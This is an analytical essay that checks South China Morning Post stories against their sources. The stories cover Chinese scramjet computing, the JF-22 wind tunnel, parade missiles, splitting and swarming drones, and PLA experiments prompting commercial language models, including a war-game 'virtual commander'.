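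The paper is about a one-dimensional computer model of a scramjet, an engine that burns fuel in air moving through it faster than sound. The model follows conditions along the length of the engine but not across its width. A model that runs quickly enough could help a controller adjust the fuel during flight. The researchers ran theirs on an embedded controller, where it became more than 6.7 times faster and never took longer than 25 milliseconds, but they did not put it in an aircraft. They warn that they modelled only the combustion chamber, and that use in a hypersonic vehicle would need further research, including a model of the air intake.

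The story's own source therefore contradicts the claim that the chip was installed in a Mach 7 vehicle. The SCMP did not mention the researchers' warning until the 17th paragraph. It also reported that the calculations had previously taken "seconds". But if a 6.7-fold improvement cut the time to 25 milliseconds, they had previously taken about a sixth of a second, unless the researchers also made a comparison with a much slower version.

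Wang's criticism is mostly fair, but Wang overstates one point. The last sentence of the abstract, which Wang reads as an admission that the work was far from practical use, is closer to a boast, since the researchers write that their methods show "promising prospects for practical implementation". The warning at the end of the paper is much better evidence for Wang's point. The SCMP also had grounds for the military connection, because one of the two institutions behind the paper, the Beijing Power Machinery Research Institute, develops missile engines.

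### The wind tunnel that was built

An older hypersonic story by Chen has held up much better. In November 2017 he reported in the SCMP that China was building the world's fastest wind tunnel in Beijing, to simulate flight at up to 12 kilometres per second. Zhao Wei, a senior scientist on the project, hoped to have it running by about 2020. On 30 May 2023 a Beijing tunnel called the JF-22 passed its official acceptance review. It belongs to the Institute of Mechanics of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, where Zhao worked, and is almost certainly the same project. Its top speed is about 10 kilometres per second.

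Chen's main claim, that China was building an exceptionally fast hypersonic tunnel, is confirmed. The evidence isn't fully independent, because much of the public information comes from the institute that built the tunnel, but a formal review of a finished facility is far stronger evidence than a scientist's account of a plan. The tunnel was about three years late and a little slower than Chen reported.

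The headline of the 2017 story about the tunnel referred to weapons that could strike the United States within 14 minutes. This figure seems to be based on a speed of 12 kilometres per second, which would cover about 10,000 kilometres in that time, roughly the distance from China to the American west coast. But 12 kilometres per second is the speed of the air that the tunnel was meant to simulate. An object moving that fast can escape the Earth's gravity, so it is a strange speed to assume for a missile, and the JF-22 is not evidence for the 14-minute claim.

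### Missiles on trucks, and one from a gun

The missiles in the 2025 parade support the general claim that China makes hypersonic weapons. Besides the CJ-1000, the parade included the anti-ship YJ-17, which Naval News judged from its shape to carry a hypersonic glider on top of a booster. The YJ-19 is the closest match to the chip story. Its air intake resembles that of the X-51, an experimental American scramjet vehicle, though Naval News says the missile may not reach hypersonic speed. The parade did not reveal what computer controls the engine.

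The YJ-20 has firmer support because footage from 2022 shows a Chinese destroyer launching a very similar missile. Observers called that missile the YJ-21 for three years, until a different missile, carried by bombers, appeared under that name at the parade. Anyone checking an older story about the "YJ-21" against the parade first has to work out which missile the reporter meant.

The parade also showed that a mock-up proves little about whether the real weapon exists. Naval News described the launchers shown for the HQ-10, a short-range defensive missile, as "somewhat crude" mock-ups, but the HQ-10 has been in service on many Chinese ships for years.

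In February 2026, Chen reported that Chinese scientists "are developing" a much smaller weapon, a hypersonic glide missile that an 80mm anti-aircraft gun could fire. It would leave the barrel at close to Mach 6 and hit aircraft more than 20 kilometres away. Mach 6 near the ground is about 2 kilometres per second, faster than the shells of modern tank guns, and the missile's steering and electronics would have to survive the launch. Chen first describes the missile as unfinished, but in the next sentence he writes in the present tense that it reaches that speed. No test or official display has turned up since, so both the project and its performance are unverified.

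## Drone swarms and AI commanders: reports of 2024 and later evidence

Outsiders can follow drone swarms more easily than a missile fired from a gun, because Chinese state television has shown several swarms. The drones in a swarm share information and divide up a job, so one person can direct many of them. In March 2024, Chen reported that researchers in Nanjing had built a drone that forms a swarm in an unusual way, by flying out in one piece and then splitting "in the blink of an eye" into two, three or six smaller drones.

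### The drone that splits

Each of the small drones has a single blade, an idea taken from the maple seed, whose one wing makes it spin as it falls and keeps it in the air for longer. The Star's *Chinese scientists create swarming drones that can rapidly multiply mid-air* (2024), a reprint of Chen's article, explains that drones usually fly much less efficiently when joined together. But Shi Zhiwei's team at the Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics reported that their joined craft flew almost twice as efficiently as an ordinary multi-propeller drone of similar size, and that after the split the small drones were still more than 40 per cent more efficient than ordinary small ones. The team tested blade shapes in a wind tunnel, with many failures, and then flew the craft both joined and separate, finding it stable in both forms.

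The paper behind the story is Tong, Shi and colleagues' *Combinable samara aircraft and controlled separation technique* (2023). (A samara is a winged seed.) It appeared in the journal's special section on new aerodynamic layouts. Chen's opening sentence calls the result "a new type of war drone unlike any ever seen on the battlefield". That description could fit any drone not yet used in battle, so it doesn't establish that the design is new.

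Separating in mid-air was not new either. The paper's reference list includes work from 2019 on maple-seed wings that descend joined and then separate. Those wings had no engine and spun as they fell, so the Nanjing team's advance was presumably a joined craft that flies well under its own power.

Chen also argues that because air defences assign weapons according to how many drones appear on radar, a sudden jump in the number could overwhelm them and shock their commanders. But a drone that splits into six adds only five targets, so an attacker would need many of them to overwhelm a serious defence. The story gives no range or payload for the small drones. It does mention that an American single-bladed drone, developed by Lockheed Martin in 2012, had too little energy and carrying capacity for long flights or complex tasks. The Chinese drones may have the same problem once they separate.

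The university supplied a photograph of the drone "in action", so a prototype very probably exists. The efficiency figures and the mid-air split are unverified because the only evidence for them comes from the team. The design does not seem to have reappeared since.

### Swarms on state television

In January 2026 the state broadcaster CCTV showed a test of another drone swarm by the PLA's National University of Defence Technology, and reported that one person could control more than 200 fixed-wing drones launched at the same time from several vehicles. Rediff's *One operator, 200 drones* (2026) took its account from the SCMP, which took it from CCTV, so the three reports count as one source.

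One person can't steer 200 aircraft individually, so "control" must mean something looser here. Xiang Xiaojia, a researcher at the university, told CCTV that every drone carries its own algorithm and that the drones divide up tasks through "autonomous negotiation". Some scout, some jam or act as decoys, and others attack. If an enemy jams them, they are supposed to plan new routes on their own. The operator presumably sets the task and watches. The footage showed researchers monitoring the status of several drones on a screen, which fits this description but can't show how much of the decision-making was automated.

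Two months later state media showed a more complete system, called Atlas. EurAsian Times' *96 Drones, One Operator* (2026) describes the demonstration, relying on CCTV and the Global Times. A launch truck carries 48 fixed-wing drones and releases one every three seconds. One command vehicle can handle up to 96 drones, or two truckloads. In the test, the drones picked out the target representing a command vehicle from three similar-looking targets and hit it.

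The organisers also chose the targets and the footage, and 96 is the system's stated capacity, not how many drones took off that day. Still, 96 may be a more useful figure than 200, because the 200 figure comes from a university's test, while the launch truck carries the logo of China Electronics Technology Group, a large state company, and was already on display at an air show in 2024.

Hosford (2026), in *China's Civil-Military Drone Fusion*, an article for an American think tank, still writes that the company "claims" to have this ability. The company's engineers had said on television that the drones can finish a mission together "even with zero signal". Hosford thinks similar claims from China's civilian drone industry lend this some credibility, but the support is thin because those claims also come from manufacturers.

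The two displays confirm that China is building drone swarms, but they don't confirm the Nanjing drone, because nothing in either display splits in flight. The Atlas drones have fixed wings and leave a truck one after another, so a radar that could detect them would show their number rising steadily. The surprise in Chen's story depends on the number jumping near the target. His story therefore counts as "confirmed in type only" if the type is small drones that divide up tasks, but not if it is a drone that splits in flight.

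The closest match so far is probably a very large drone called the Jiutian. It weighs up to 16 tonnes at take-off and can carry 6 tonnes of weapons or cargo, including swarms of small drones, according to Kadidal, in *China's Jiutian drone swarm-launching UAV conducts first flight*. CCTV showed its first flight in December 2025. Chen wrote in his 2024 story that the Americans had imagined large aircraft delivering their maple-seed drones, but the cost and the risk of being shot down "proved prohibitive". China built the large aircraft anyway, although a first flight doesn't show that it can release a swarm.

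Red Diamond's *China's UAS Revolution Advances From Prototype to Practical Application* (2025), a US Army assessment, describes a much simpler job that PLA drones already do. In one training mission, a drone relayed targeting data to helicopters flying too low for radar to detect, and the helicopters used the data to lock on to their target.

### Two drones and the US homeland

On 19 December 2025, a week after the Jiutian footage, Chen reported a test in which one drone found another in flight, followed it and docked with its refuelling pod, without human control. According to the headline, this "extends China's drone swarm delivery range to US homeland". In the story's first sentence, Chen wrote far more cautiously that Northwestern Polytechnical University had carried out what "could be" China's first openly reported test of this kind.

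The test involved one tanker and one receiver, not a swarm. Chen calls both aircraft unidentified, so their ranges can't be looked up. The American west coast is about 10,000 kilometres from China. A tanker meeting a drone halfway would have to arrive with fuel to spare, so it would need to be large or be refuelled itself. The swarm would also need a carrier aircraft, perhaps a drone like the Jiutian, but nothing connects the Jiutian to this test.

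Autonomous docking is a hard problem, and a working solution would matter for any long-range drone. The test is unverified, since Chen attributes it only to "scientists involved in the project". The headline's range is also unverified, and docking two drones could not have demonstrated it.

### The laboratory and the chatbot

There is even less to film when the subject is command software, so the papers matter more. On 12 January 2024 the South China Morning Post's *China’s military lab AI connects to commercial large language models* reported that a PLA laboratory had connected a military AI to two commercial ones, Baidu's Ernie and iFlyTek's Spark. Both are large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. The military AI supposedly turned sensor data and reports from front-line units into words or images, passed them on, and then wrote its own follow-up questions, "completely free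 of human involvement". (It isn't clear who wrote the story.)

The source was a paper by Sun Yifeng and colleagues at the PLA's Information Engineering University. As the translations in Pekingnology show, it proposes a design for a "situation awareness agent", a program that would predict how a battle is going to develop. The researchers call their work "a preliminary idea and attempt". To try out part of the idea, they gave the two commercial models three prompts and wrote down the answers:

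1. They gave Ernie a list of Libyan and American forces and asked how the Americans would attack. Ernie divided the aircraft between the phases of a raid.
2. They asked Ernie how Libya should respond. It suggested, among other things, concentrating air-defence missiles around cities such as Tripoli and Benghazi.
3. They gave Spark a map from the 1991 Gulf War and asked what each formation would do next. Spark answered that the American 18th Airborne Corps would advance towards Basra.

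So people supplied the information, and there was no military AI for Ernie to interact with. The SCMP also wrote that the military AI had drawn the map, but Wang found two public copies of it with the same arrows and parachute symbols.

The SCMP reported that the models "successfully predicted the next move of the US military" in a simulated invasion of Libya in 2011, but the F-111 bombers and the attack on Gaddafi's barracks in the prompt belong to the American raid of 1986. Wang's colleague Yuxuan Jia points out that Ernie could have learned about such a well-known event from its training data, in which case a correct answer would be closer to memory than to prediction. The researchers themselves found Ernie's answers too general to help a commander much, though they thought the map had made Spark's more specific.

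The first version of the story said that the laboratory had "forged a physical link" with the two models, which would imply that the companies had cooperated. Baidu denied any partnership the next day, a Saturday. It said that if the researchers had used its model, they must have used the version open to everyone. According to Mobile World Live's *Baidu denies military AI connection*, the company also said it had not provided "any tailored service". Baidu's shares still fell 11.5 per cent in Hong Kong on Monday, their biggest drop since 2022, and the company lost about HK$36 billion in value.

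The SCMP had by then changed the wording, but it did not flag the change until 6:04 that evening, after trading had closed. Its correction, which Pekingnology quotes, ends with "There is no dedicated line between the two." (Wang's 2025 article puts the correction on Tuesday, but it also gets the dates of that week wrong. The 2024 article, written the same night, is more reliable.)

The newspaper's own correction contradicts the claim of a physical link. But the amended story still wrongly says that the laboratory "tested its AI system" on Ernie and that the military AI generates prompts by itself. The paper only proposes such a system.

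Wang is right about the paper, but "there wasn't a military AI to begin with" may be too broad a claim about the team. Pekingnology lists some of the team's other publications, including a 2022 title about generating strategies for software agents in land combat. Sun's group may well have had programs that play war games, but the Baidu paper doesn't describe connecting one to Ernie.

### The virtual commander

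Chen's *Chinese scientists create and cage world’s first AI commander* (June 2024) reported on software for larger war games. A team under the senior engineer Jia Chenxing, at the Joint Operations College of the National Defence University in Shijiazhuang, had created a "virtual commander" that led simulated forces from every branch of the PLA. The team had modelled it on human commanders, including their experience, ways of thinking, personality and flaws. The team's paper had come out in May, in a journal that Chen calls *Common Control & Simulation*. This is probably a slip for *Command Control & Simulation*, which had also published the Baidu paper, and would make the source harder to find.

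The program was written for war games, so its "unprecedented supreme command authority" covers only simulated units. The headline's "cage" suggests that something dangerous is being contained. Chen supports this to the extent that he writes that the program is "strictly confined to a laboratory" and that China forbids AI to lead its forces. The program's flaws also make sense in a war game. It stands in for senior officers, who presumably don't have time for hundreds of simulated wars, and a stand-in that never made human mistakes would be a poor substitute for them.

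The "world's first" claim is harder to judge. Programs that play one side in a war game are not new, as the 2022 paper from Sun's group suggests. The new element would have to be either the rank, with a single program commanding all the services together, or the imitation of a personality. Other armed forces might have similar software that they haven't disclosed.

This story was not among the nine that Wang compared with their papers. Chen's account is therefore the main evidence for the strong claim that the program mirrors a human commander "in all ways". Both the system and its abilities are unverified. A tender for the software, or a PLA account of an exercise that used it, would be much better evidence than another description by its makers.

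### Software that advises

There is better evidence for less dramatic software that helps officers understand a situation and plan. CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List*, a study of PLA procurement, reports evidence that the PLA is using Chinese large language models and looking for advanced American-designed chips. The study covers AI for command, intelligence and targeting. Procurement notices show what an army wants, but not whether the supplier delivered it or whether it works.

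In *Artificial Eyes* (June 2025), Recorded Future, a company that analyses security threats, judged that the PLA and China's defence industry had "very likely" adapted foreign and domestic language models for intelligence work, and that the PLA had "likely" bought generative AI for it. The tools can reportedly analyse data, answer questions and make recommendations. The Jamestown Foundation's *PRC's Adaptation of Open-Source LLM for Military and Security Purposes* describes similar uses, such as live translation and extracting facts from large amounts of material. In October 2025 Reuters reported on military planning with DeepSeek, a Chinese language model.

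China's first military language model may predate the Baidu story. *An Analysis of China's First Military LLM*, from China: Technosphere, a newsletter on Chinese technology, dates the model's launch to 2023 and lists planning and the allocation of forces among its uses. If that's right, the SCMP had found a real trend but illustrated it with a paper that contained almost nothing. The general claim that the PLA is trying out language models for military work is confirmed. None of this confirms the virtual commander, because recommending a plan to an officer is different from replacing the officer.

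In its 2026 statements, the PLA still insisted that humans must command, which agrees with what Chen wrote about the rules in 2024. These statements describe policy, and outsiders can't see how closely a staff officer checks a machine's advice before passing it on. Chao Kong, not Chen, wrote a similar SCMP story in April 2026 about an AI adviser for battalion commanders, so it counts neither for nor against Chen.

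In 2018, the SCMP had already reported a plan for this kind of adviser, which would help the commanders of Chinese nuclear submarines make decisions. That claim is still unverified. The later evidence on language models makes it more plausible that the navy would want such a system, but not that it has used one at sea.
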